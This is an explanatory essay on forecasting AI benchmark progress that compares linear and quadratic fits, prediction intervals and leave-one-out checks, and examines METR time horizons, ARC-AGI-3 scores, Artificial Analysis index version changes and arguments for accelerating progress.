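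The accuracy of the SWE-bench Verified forecast depends on which scores are used to check it. Digital Applied (2026) found Claude Fable 5 at the top of a public leaderboard in June 2026 with 95.0%. The forecast of 90% around March 2026 was for reported scores like these, so it was at most about three months too early, well within its interval. But in Epoch AI's listing, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77% in November 2025 and the best score a year later was only 83%, so no model had reached 90% eight months after the central date. Digital Applied notes that 99 of the leaderboard's 100 entries came from the models' own developers, and that the scaffold alone can change a score by 10 to 20 points.

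The simple-scaffold forecast of 54% looks much too low beside the 77% in Epoch AI's listing, though the two scaffolds differed. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might improve faster than their forecasts suggested. Nearly all their data came from models trained before the shift to reasoning, so a backtest on those models could not have shown whether this would happen.

### A six-month test and a three-year forecast

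Some of the test windows in that study covered only two months, while the forecasts extended almost two years ahead. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence about longer periods. Epoch AI's main test horizon of six months is better, but many target dates are several years away.

For the index that went from 6 to 14 points a year, which curve is more accurate depends on how long after the last record they are tested. If the faster rate continues, the quadratic will be 2.4 points too high after half a year and the single line will be 5.6 points too low, so the quadratic would do better in a six-month test. After about 20 months, the line becomes more accurate. Three years after the last record, the quadratic will be 25 points too high and the line 16 too low.

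Longer tests would be more informative, but there isn't enough history for many of them. Only 22 months passed between the ECI cutoff in June 2024 and the publication of Epoch AI's study in April 2026, which is enough for three separate six-month periods but not for one of three years. The expanding window produces more than three forecast errors, but the periods overlap, so a single event such as the arrival of reasoning models affects most of them. A forecaster could start the test in 2022 or 2023, but the first fits would then use only two or three uncertain scores, too few for a quadratic to predict anything.

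## Extrapolating far from a few points

Forecasters usually show the uncertainty of a distant forecast with a prediction interval, a range that should contain a new score with a stated probability, often 95%. For a series as short as the invented one (9, 14, 18, 26 and 43, spaced six months apart), the interval soon becomes very wide.

### How the interval widens with distance

The variance of the difference between a new score and the predicted one is

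Line: s²(1 + 1/5 + u²/10)
Quadratic: s²(1 + 1/5 + u²/10 + (u² − 2)²/14)

Here u is again the time in half-years from the middle record, and s² is the residual variance, 22 for the line and 5 for the quadratic. Each term in the brackets stands for one source of error. The 1 is the scatter of a single new score around the curve, and the 1/5 is the error in the average level, which five records determine only roughly. The term u²/10 comes from error in the slope, since a slope that is wrong by one point per half-year makes the prediction wrong by u points. The last term comes from error in the curvature and grows much faster with distance.

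The 95% interval is the prediction plus or minus a multiplier times the square root of this variance. For a long series the multiplier is 1.96. With so few records it is 3.18 for the line, which has three degrees of freedom, and 4.30 for the quadratic, which has two.

| Years after last record | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 ± 19 | 42 ± 13 |
| 1 | 54 ± 25 | 82 ± 39 |
| 2 | 70 ± 33 | 138 ± 90 |
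| 3 | 86 ± 41 | 210 ± 162 |

The quadratic's interval is narrower than the line's on the day of the last record but far wider a year later. The line reaches 90 in April 2029, with an interval of ± 43, and the quadratic reaches it in March 2027, with an interval of ± 46. The quadratic is therefore about as uncertain after 14 months as the line is after 39, and the curvature term accounts for 87% of its variance. Using the normal multiplier of 1.96 instead of the t multiplier would give intervals of ± 27 and ± 21, which are much too narrow.

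An interval for the date is more useful than one for the score. It contains every date on which a score of 90 would lie inside the 95% prediction interval. This interval runs from June 2027 to July 2035 for the line, while for the quadratic it begins in August 2026 and has no end. The records are compatible with a slight downward bend, so the lower edge of the quadratic's prediction interval never rises above 49.

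These intervals assume that the curve has the right shape. If the trend is a straight line, the score in March 2027 should be between 30 and 83, which excludes the quadratic's forecast of 90. Neither interval includes the uncertainty about which curve is right, and the two curves give target dates 25 months apart.

### Why records break the error formulas

Like the F test and AIC, the formulas assume independent, equally large errors, which record scores don't have.

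The formulas don't reflect the rule that each record must beat the one before. The line's interval for January 2027 starts at 29, although the record is already 43 and can't fall.

Records also come in bursts, and models released within a few weeks of each other often improve because of the same new training method. If the errors of neighboring records have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 17 records is only about as precise as the average of six independent ones. An interval calculated as if all 17 were independent would be about 40% too narrow.

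Measurement error also varies from score to score. In Epoch AI's historical data, Megatron-Turing NLG's uncertainty interval is 33 points wide and Gemini 3 Pro's is 6. If measurement were the only source of error, a properly weighted fit would give Gemini 3 Pro about 30 times as much weight as Megatron-Turing NLG. But models also differ from the trend for real reasons, so the right weights are closer together, and the forecaster has to estimate how much of the scatter comes from these real differences.

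Eight attempts at one task give far less information than single attempts at eight separate tasks, because a model that solves a task once will probably solve it again. Nguyen and Fithian examined how often all of a model's attempts at the same METR task had the same result. This happened for 83% of the combinations of model and task, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

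A simulation can deal with some of these problems. The forecaster draws a random score for every model from its uncertainty interval, rebuilds the best-so-far series, refits the curve and records the target date, then repeats this a thousand times. The spread of dates will reflect the selection of lucky scores and the unequal errors. It will still be too narrow if the models share errors, for example because one mistimed task affects them all, and the simulation still assumes that the curve has the right shape.

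### Removing the last record

A simpler check is to remove one record, refit both curves and see how much the predicted dates change. For each case, the table gives the number of years from January 1, 2026 until the curve reaches a score of 90.

| Record removed | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 | 1.16 |
| January 2024 (9) | 2.66 | 0.93 |
| July 2024 (14) | 3.25 | 1.08 |
| January 2025 (18) | 3.19 | 1.16 |
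| July 2025 (26) | 2.90 | 1.20 |
| January 2026 (43) | 5.41 | 2.22 |

The last record affects both dates far more than any other. Removing it moves the line's date back by 26 months and the quadratic's by almost 13. Removing any other record moves the line's date by about seven months at most and the quadratic's by less than three.

The fits without the last record are also the ones the forecaster would have made half a year earlier, so comparing them with that record tests their prediction intervals. The first four records happen to lie close to a straight line, and the line's 95% interval for January 2026 was 21 to 40. The actual score was 43. The quadratic's interval included 43, but it ran from −8 to 76.

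On real data the change can be even larger. A quadratic fitted to the five ECI records from April to November 2025 reaches 160 in early April 2026. Without the last record, Gemini 3 Pro, the quadratic peaks at 150.3 in late September 2025 and never reaches 160. Leaving out the same record moves the line's date only from late July 2026 to about New Year 2027. In Epoch AI's later data, the record had passed 160 by June 9, 2026, so both forecasts from the shorter series would have been badly wrong.

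Every forecast of this kind should include a check of how far the date moves when one record is removed, which takes a few minutes. If it moves by years, the forecast depends mainly on that record, and the forecaster should look closely at how it was measured. Even if the date barely moves, the forecast may be wrong, because all the records may come from a period unlike the years ahead.

### Textbook advice on quadratic trends

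In *Nonlinear regression*, a section of their forecasting textbook, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos (2018) advise against forecasting with quadratic or higher-order trends because the extrapolated values are often unrealistic. They prefer a trend made of straight pieces, which they illustrate with winning times in the Boston marathon since 1897, placing bends at 1940 and 1980. This trend fitted better than a single line or an exponential, and its forecasts looked sensible. But moving the second bend by five years would have changed those forecasts considerably, so this method also depends heavily on a choice near the end of the data.

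A Broadcom software manual recommends avoiding quadratic and cubic trends when a series has fewer than 30 observations. Hardly any series of AI records is that long. But 30 is only a rule of thumb, and a strong bend can be visible in far fewer points.

Evidence also suggests that even straight-line forecasts tend to overshoot. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested a method that gradually flattens a trend as the forecast extends further ahead. On 1,001 time series, it was more accurate than methods based on a linear trend, especially for forecasts far ahead. A quadratic with positive curvature instead makes the trend steeper over time.

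How far this applies to AI is uncertain. A single line fitted to the ECI records up to December 2025 was 7.9 points too low by November 2026, and flattening it would have increased the error. The general finding is a good reason to want specific evidence that acceleration will continue, such as a known cause that is still operating, before trusting a quadratic over several years, but it is not enough to rule acceleration out.

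### A line through two points

The extreme case is a series of two scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of an AGI Score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

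OpenAI released the two models in March 2023 and August 2025, so the score rose by about 12.5 points a year. A straight line through both points reaches 95% in August 2028. This calculation is only an illustration, not the method of Hendrycks and colleagues.

Infinitely many quadratics pass through the same two points. They all have the form

27 + 12.5t + ct(t − 2.4)

where t is the number of years since the release of GPT-4. The last term is zero on both release dates, so c can have any value without affecting the fit.

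| c | Change in the yearly gain, per year | Date of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4 points | June 2027 |
| 0 (the line) | none | August 2028 |
| −0.5 | −1 point | September 2029 |
| −1 | −2 points | never (peaks at 82%) |

All of these curves fit the data points with zero error. Even the line has no degrees of freedom left, so the forecaster can't calculate a residual variance or a prediction interval. The August 2028 date comes entirely from the assumption that progress is linear.

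The scores for the ten abilities give a reason to doubt that assumption. GPT-5 already has the full 10% for mathematics and for reading and writing, so the 10 points they contributed to the 30-point gain since GPT-4 can't be repeated. Speed, memory retrieval and memory storage didn't improve at all, and they account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 still lacks. If the forecaster fits a separate line to each ability and stops it at 10%, the total never goes above 77%.

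That is probably too pessimistic, because an ability that hasn't improved yet can start to improve. Both models scored zero for storing new memories, and a system can't reach 95% without at least half of the points for it. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) thought this ability would need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, while ordinary research and engineering could probably close the other gaps. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

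The line's date is close to the middle of Khoja's estimate, but this does little to support the line. The estimate is a judgment about particular research problems, and many other curves through the same two points would have given dates just as close to it.

### A flat start on ARC-AGI-3

More scores don't necessarily help if they are all near zero. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games without instructions, so the AI must work out the rules and the goal by playing. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than a human baseline. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, as Buntz (2026) reported six months later in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

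| Result (2026) | Model | Score, standard setup | New record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Yes |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | No |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | No |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Yes |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Yes |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Yes |

The May scores are from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the July scores from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the September score from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

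In May, a forecaster had one record score and two lower scores from newer models. A line fitted to all three would have sloped downward. The best-so-far series had only one point, which is too few to fit a curve. These scores would have looked much the same whether later scores stayed near zero for years or for only two more months.

The first sign of progress didn't help much either in predicting GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% in early September. A straight line from the March record through GPT-5.6 Sol's score would have given between 10% and 13%, depending on the exact date in July. A straight line on the logit scale, which suits the start of an S-curve better, would have given roughly 15% to 35%.

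Part of the flat start came from test conditions that greatly understated what the models could do. The standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. When OpenAI reran the model with two settings that kept the reasoning and summarized earlier parts of the game, its score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports reaching 99% on the benchmark's public games in July with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, using a program that had the models write each game's rules as code and test that code against what happened.

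GPT-6 Astra's results varied just as widely. In the standard setup, it scored from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort. With an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting. A forecast that some model would reach 90% by the end of September 2026 was therefore correct if adapter scores count, but Astra's best standard score was 27 points short. ARC Prize now reports the two setups separately. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with an adapter by December.

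Developers' priorities may also have affected the scores. Opus 5 was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder notes that Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 than it did on ARC-AGI-3. This difference doesn't prove that Anthropic targeted ARC-AGI-3, but no curve fitted to the early scores could predict when a developer might target the benchmark.

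### Four trends that fit METR's data equally well

METR's time horizons draw on much more data, with thousands of attempts at more than 200 tasks, but the shape of the trend is still hard to determine. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reanalyzed the Time Horizon 1.1 data with a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty. Moss then tried four trends for ability over time.

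A linear trend in ability means the time horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic trend allows faster growth, the power law can curve upward or downward, and the saturating trend levels off. All four fitted the data about equally well. The table shows when the 50% time horizon would reach one month and 125 years of human work, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Trend | One month | 125 years |
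|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic dates are 10 months apart for the nearer target and 31 months apart for the more distant one. As in the invented series, the line's interval excludes the quadratic's central date for both targets. Moss also warns that all the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

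Moss also tried a fifth trend, in which ability becomes infinite on a particular date. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a range of values considered plausible before seeing the data, and the data normally narrow it. Here the range of dates hardly changed, so the data contained almost no information about whether or when such a singularity would happen.

The equal fits are slightly weaker evidence than they appear. The comparison scores each trend on how well it predicts whether individual attempts succeed. A model's results on other tasks are already good evidence of its ability, so a wrong trend over time may lower the score only a little. METR's older data contain more information about the long-run shape, and a commenter on the post expected them to favor a linear trend or a power law close to it. Moss repeated the analysis with all the data and again found little difference in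 fit, although the smooth trends fit poorly around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when the pace visibly changed.

The dates also depend on the required success rate. If a model must succeed on 80% of randomly chosen tasks of a given length, the linear trend reaches 125 years in August 2034 instead of July 2032, and the quadratic in December 2030 instead of December 2029. These later dates are especially uncertain because estimates of the 80% horizons differ widely. Moss's estimates for current models are far shorter than METR's, but a statistician who works with METR replied that a similar analysis had produced horizons about twice as long as METR's.

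The choice of how to estimate the horizons can also change the shape of the trend. In a March 2026 note, METR found that its modeling assumptions mattered most for the newest and strongest models, which were close to the limit of the task suite. Leaving out the public tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. At the doubling time of 4.3 months in Moss's linear model, that reduction equals about three months of progress. It would apply almost entirely to the last point, which has the greatest influence on the curvature.

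Surprisingly, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 when METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than its actual performance. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted success curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks above 30 hours that could correct this.

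Errors in the task lengths probably exaggerate the newest horizons as well. METR estimated that 80% of individual human completion times were within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks in such data are often ones whose length somebody overestimated. Correcting for this might shorten the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The effect was small for models before Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the alternative analyses METR tried gave results within its published intervals, and it considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

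All of these results concern tasks that people can finish in 30 hours or less. At 2,000 working hours a year, 125 years is 250,000 hours, more than 8,000 times as long as the longest task in the suite. In their October 2026 reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian found no reason to assume that the roughly linear relationship between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI would hold for longer tasks. The relationship is already nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, and it could become flat or steep again beyond a day. If it were flat, a small gain in ability would lengthen the time horizon enormously. If it were steep, the horizon would grow slowly even if ability kept rising at the same rate.

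## A published forecast and what happened next

In early 2026, a hobbyist fitted a line and a quadratic to the record scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and published the results as *Statistical analysis of LLM advancement*. The quadratic's first target date was in August 2026, so it can be checked much sooner than a forecast for 2032.

The in-sample MSE was 26.88 for the line and 7.78 for the quadratic, giving RMSEs of 5.18 and 2.79 points. The forecaster concluded that the quadratic described progress better. If the series had at least seven records, the quadratic's improvement in fit would have been significant at the 5% level in an F test.

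The forecaster also cited outside evidence of acceleration, including Epoch AI's finding that the ECI began rising faster in April 2024. Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024. Each finding describes a single change of pace, which is only weak evidence that progress would keep speeding up.

The record was about 48 at the time, and the forecaster dated a 50% rise and a doubling.

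| Target | Line | Quadratic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 (50% higher) | December 2027 | August 2026 | 16 months |
| 96 (double) | April 2029 | February 2027 | 26 months |

The same two fits for open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, and for speed gave dates even further apart.

### Reconstructing the curves

These dates are enough to recover both curves approximately. The line gains 24 points in the 16 months between its two dates, or 1.5 points a month. Traced back to January 2026, it stood at 37.5, about 10 points below the record. The quadratic gains the same 24 points in six months, or 4 a month. Assuming that it passed through 48 in January, the curves are

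Line: 37.5 + 1.5m
Quadratic: 48 + 3.12m + 0.044m²

where m is the number of months since January 2026.

| Month | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 37.5 | 48 |
| June 2026 | 45 | 65 |
| August 2026 | 48 | 72 |
| February 2027 | 57 | 96 |
| December 2027 | 72 | 143 |

The line predicts a score for August 2026 that a model already had in January. The quadratic passes 100, the index's maximum score, in March 2027.

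The reconstruction is rough because the dates are given only to the month. Moving each date by half a month can put the quadratic's June value anywhere from 62 to 67. The January score matters less, since raising or lowering it by 4 points changes the June value by only 0.7.

The reconstructed quadratic also bends very little during 2026. A straight line starting at 48 in January with the quadratic's slope on that date, 3.1 points a month, would reach 72 in early September, only about three weeks after the quadratic does. Most of the 16-month gap therefore comes from the fitted line's low starting point and gentle slope, and very little from future acceleration.

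### The record in June 2026

On June 7, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 61.4, according to *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), MEO Advisors' copy of the leaderboard. Two days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9. The index had been on version 4.0 since January, so the comparison with the forecast is fairly direct.

The quadratic's value for June almost exactly matched Fable 5's score. Two days earlier, it would have looked about 3 points too high. The line was 16 points too low before Fable 5 and 20 points too low afterward. About half of the 20 points came from the line's late start. A line with the same slope that began at 48 would have reached 55.5 in June, which is still more than 9 points too low.

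The quadratic was clearly more accurate than the linear fit over these five months. But a straight line with the quadratic's January slope would have reached 63.6 in June, between the records before and after Fable 5's release. The June scores therefore support the quadratic's estimate of how fast the record was rising in early 2026. They give hardly any evidence of whether the rise was still accelerating, which matters much more for estimating a date in 2027.

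### Ten versions in a year

Artificial Analysis changed the index a week after Fable 5's launch and has changed it repeatedly since. Its version history lists four versions up to February 2025 and four more during the rest of that year, one of which lasted a single day. The company had used another ten by December 1, 2026.

| Version | In use (2026) | Main changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January to June | Three older tests out; office work, physics research and factual reliability in | GPT-5.2: 73 to 50 |
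| 4.1 | June to August | Three tests upgraded, one removed, more weight on agentic tasks | Fable 5: 64.9 to 60 |
| 4.1.1 | August to September | New AI graders, corrected customer-service test | Fable 5: 60 to 62 |
| 4.2 and 4.3 | September | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, AutomationBench-AA and Terminal-Bench 4.0 in | Fable 5: 62 to 50 |
| 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 | September to October | New judges and a new way to calculate Elo ratings | |
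| 5.0 | October to November | Four tests removed, three added, harder physics questions | Fable 5.1: 53 to 50 |
| 5.0.1 | November | Physics answers regraded | |
| 5.0.2 | By December 1 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 in | |

Version 5.0.2 appears on Artificial Analysis' *AI 趋势*, the Chinese edition of the company's trends page.

The largest drop came with version 4.0, which was meant to leave room for improvement because the leading models had nearly mastered some of the old tests. VentureBeat reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50. Changing the tests therefore moved scores far more than the index's measurement error, which the company estimated at less than ±1% (95% interval), according to VentureBeat.

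The leading models lost different numbers of points between versions 3.0 and 4.0, so a forecaster could not correct for the change by adding the same number back to every score. Aigazine's *AI Model Index Shows Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Leading* reported that those two models tied at 73 on version 3.0, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 70. On version 4.0, The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported 50 for GPT-5.2, 49 for Opus 4.5 and 48 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini had lost 25 points and Opus 21, which put Opus ahead of Gemini.

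Later versions also changed the gaps between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) had held back updates for months to keep the index stable during major launches, then began to release parts of version 5 early because the models were improving so quickly. On version 4.2, released on September 4, GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 4 points. Neither model had changed five days later, but the lead was 6 points on version 4.3, as Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported.

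OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on version 4.3 of the index. On version 5.0, Fable 5.1 fell to 50, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, while Astra was at 57 by late November. The regrading of the physics test in version 5.0.1 can explain only a small part of this difference, because that test counts for a tenth of the index.

The published scores of the three leading models, Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each rose by 2 points with the version 4.1.1 patch, more than the forecaster's line gains in a month. Artificial Analysis (2026) described the patch's effect as small, with most models moving by less than a point.

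The version changes affected the open-weights series more. MiniMax M3, one of the leading open-weights models, fell from 54.7 to 44 when version 4.1 replaced 4.0. In July, another open-weights model, Kimi K3, scored 57 on version 4.1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. By September, Artificial Analysis had given it a score of 44 on version 4.3. Plotted without version numbers, these scores would show a sharp fall, a sharp rise and another sharp fall within four months.

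Someone who combined the versions into one best-so-far series for all models would see no progress. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a score of 66 on September 1, 2026, and called that the highest it had measured, but the record in the combined series would still have been the 73 that GPT-5.2 scored on version 3.0 less than a year before.

### Scoring the August date

The target of 72 was a score on version 4.0, but by August the company was publishing scores on 4.1 and then 4.1.1. The forecast can therefore be checked only approximately, by linking the versions through models that have scores on more than one of them.

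The simplest way to convert scores between the two versions is to take the difference for one model and assume it is the same for all others. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on version 4.0 and 62 on version 4.1.1, so adding 2.9 points converts a newer score to the old scale. Opus 5 led in August with 63, which becomes about 66, and Fable 5.1's 66 becomes about 69. The newer scores are rounded to whole points, so each result could be off by up to a point, but both are below 72.

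More linking models should make the conversion more reliable, but only if the forecaster combines them sensibly. At least seven models have scores on both version 4.0 and version 4.1. The 4.0 scores come from MEO Advisors and from Fable 5's launch, and the 4.1 scores come from Artificial Analysis's (2026) announcement of that version.

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
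| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | 11.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | 10.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | 7.5 |

Fable 5.1 came out after version 4.1.1 had replaced version 4.1. The three leading models gained 2 points in that patch, so Fable 5.1's score of 66 on version 4.1.1 corresponds to about 64 on version 4.1. There are three obvious ways to convert that 64 to version 4.0.

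- Adding the average drop of all seven models, 8.1 points, gives 72.1.
- Adding the average drop of the top three, 5.2 points, gives 69.2.
- Fitting a straight line that predicts the old scores from the new ones gives 66.7.

With the first method, Fable 5.1 reached the target on 1 September. But that method applies the large losses of weaker models to a model at the top of the scale, where the losses were only about 5 points. Version 4.1 gave more weight to agentic tasks and made some of them harder, which spread the models further apart. In the fitted line, one point on version 4.1 equals only about 0.6 points on version 4.0. The third method accounts for this, although it has to extend the line slightly beyond the highest linking model.

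The most reasonable estimate for September 1 is therefore 67 to 69. The quadratic was 3 to 5 points too high, and the record was one to two months behind it. August was too early, but the fitted line had a much larger error in the other direction. It does not reach 67 until September 2027, about a year after the record did.

The wording of the target could also have mattered. On June 16, Fable 5 had the highest score on version 4.1, but users couldn't access it. The best model they could use, Opus 4.8, scored 4 points lower. A forecast about the best released model would have been checked against a different score that day than one about the best usable model.

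### The doubling in February 2027

The quadratic's second date now looks much less likely. The linked record rose by less than 3 points a month from January to the start of September, and by at most about 1.5 points a month between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the same pace as the line. To reach 96 by mid-February, the record would have to rise by about 5 points a month after Fable 5.1. Three months between two releases is too short to establish a slowdown, especially right after a large jump, but the required pace is well above anything in the linked series for 2026.

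The target is also close to the maximum score, as the forecaster recognized. Humanity's Last Exam counted for 12% of the index in version 4.1. Fable 5 had scored 53% on it, so even perfect results on every other test would have given the model only about 94. A score of 96 requires near-perfect results on almost everything, including questions whose answer keys may be wrong.

Nobody is likely to observe such a score on version 4.0. None of its ten tests survives unchanged in version 5.0.1, and converting scores through the versions in between would depend heavily on which model was used. The correction from 4.3 to the 5.0 series, for example, is 3 points in one direction for Fable 5.1 and 4 points in the other for Astra. Only running the original tests again could properly settle the February date.

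The linear fit's dates have the same problem, but its forecast of a score of 72 in December 2027 already looks far too late. When Fable 5.1 came out, 15 months before that date, the record was at most about 5 points below 72 on the linked scale.

### Keeping a forecast checkable

The forecast should have named the index version and the date on which the forecaster copied the scores, which would have avoided most of this uncertainty. The date is needed as well as the version because Artificial Analysis recalculated its office-work ratings and replaced two AI graders while version 4.0 was in use. Those changes may explain why the forecaster's starting record was about 48, although GPT-5.2 had scored 50 when version 4.0 launched.

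*AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026), a page in a gallery of AI model architectures, describes a careful way to record the scores. The gallery shows the version beside each score and gives the date of the data, November 2, 2026. It keeps the last version 4.3.2 scores in separate fields, and if a model has no version 5.0 score, the gallery leaves that field empty rather than using the older score. The update program stops on an error, so old scores cannot enter a new data set.

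Artificial Analysis publishes estimated scores for some models before it has tested them, and Raschka's gallery copies those estimates. A forecaster should mark them as estimates, because if they make up many of the early scores in a series, the slope of the fitted curve depends partly on how Artificial Analysis produced them.

Saving the data matters because the company replaces the published scores with each new version. The blogger datamager had to recover old leaderboards from the Internet Archive after noticing that the top score had gone from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later, even though the models had plainly improved. By datamager's calculation, one version change had changed the published scores by about 30% on average and by up to 50%.

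To put four periods of the index on one scale, datamager used item response theory, the statistical method that keeps scores on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, comparable from year to year. The SAT repeats some questions whose difficulty is already known. datamager instead used released models as the fixed points, because they stay the same while questions can leak into training data. If every model does badly on a new test, the test is rated as difficult and the models keep their old ratings. The scale has no upper limit. It puts OpenAI's o1 at 1200, GPT-5 at 1571 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1900.

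Keeping old ratings fixed makes a forecast easy to check, but an early mistake stays in the series. With the ECI, which the forecaster had considered using instead, new results can correct old errors but can also change the record that a forecaster started from. Like the ECI, Artificial Analysis's Progress Index is based on item response theory.

Even with a consistent scale, it is still uncertain how fast the record will rise. The same linked history on datamager's scale gives rates of both 302 and 519 points a year. The lower rate leads to about 2,346 at the end of 2027, and the higher rate leads to about 2,667.

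Linking also takes time, because the company first has to run the new tests on older models. When Raschka updated the gallery on November 2, only 15 of the 87 models with a matching Artificial Analysis page had a total score on version 5.0. A forecaster who needs a link immediately after a change may have only a few models to use, and should check that some of them are close to the current record.

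It is hard to predict how long a version will last. Datamager estimated when each test would become too easy, meaning that the best models should score above 90%. The estimate for Terminal-Bench 2.1 was about October 2026, and Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% on September 1. But datamager expected SciCode, a test of scientific programming, to remain useful past 2028. Artificial Analysis removed it from the index in October 2026, although the highest score it had reported eight weeks earlier was only 62%.

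## Choosing between the curves and reporting the forecast

Even with a clean series from a single version of an index, a forecaster often can't tell from the scores alone which curve to choose. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, for example, found that four trends fitted the time horizons about equally well but gave very different dates. The forecaster then has to judge what causes progress and whether that cause will grow stronger or weaker before the target date.

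### The case for acceleration

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has made the most detailed case for accelerating progress. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from METR's time-horizon trend and gives two reasons the trend could bend upward.

One reason progress could accelerate is that AI speeds up AI research. Models already write code for the people who build the next models, so better models could lead to still better ones in less time. The group thinks this is probably happening already but doesn't know how large the effect is. It would speed up progress on almost any benchmark.

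The other reason applies only to time horizons. If AI systems eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, their time horizon will be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, adds that if AI systems gain skills at a constant rate, each doubling of the time horizon should take less time than the one before. He reasons that going from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks takes many new skills, but somebody who can work well for a day needs few new ones to work for ten days.

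Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) points out that several people can't usefully share the job of fixing one small bug, but a year-long software project is often a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each. An AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by handing out pieces to copies of itself. According to the post, this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

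The infinite-horizon argument is the weaker part of the case. As *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* points out, if superintelligence requires faster-than-exponential growth, that could equally mean the current path doesn't lead to superintelligence. A superhuman system might also have a finite horizon, if it succeeded at half of all million-year tasks and failed most of the longer ones. The post finds the skills argument more plausible, but cautions that AI systems can already pass many companies' work trials without being able to do the jobs.

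### Doublings that keep getting shorter

Kokotajlo's example is a trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, the total for all of them is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

With a first doubling of seven months, METR's original long-run figure, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months.

| Doublings | Growth in the horizon | Months if every doubling takes 7 | Months if each takes 10% less |
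|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 35 | 29 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 70 | 46 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 140 | 61 |
| 30 | about 1 billion times | 210 | 67 |
| No limit | infinite | never | 70 |

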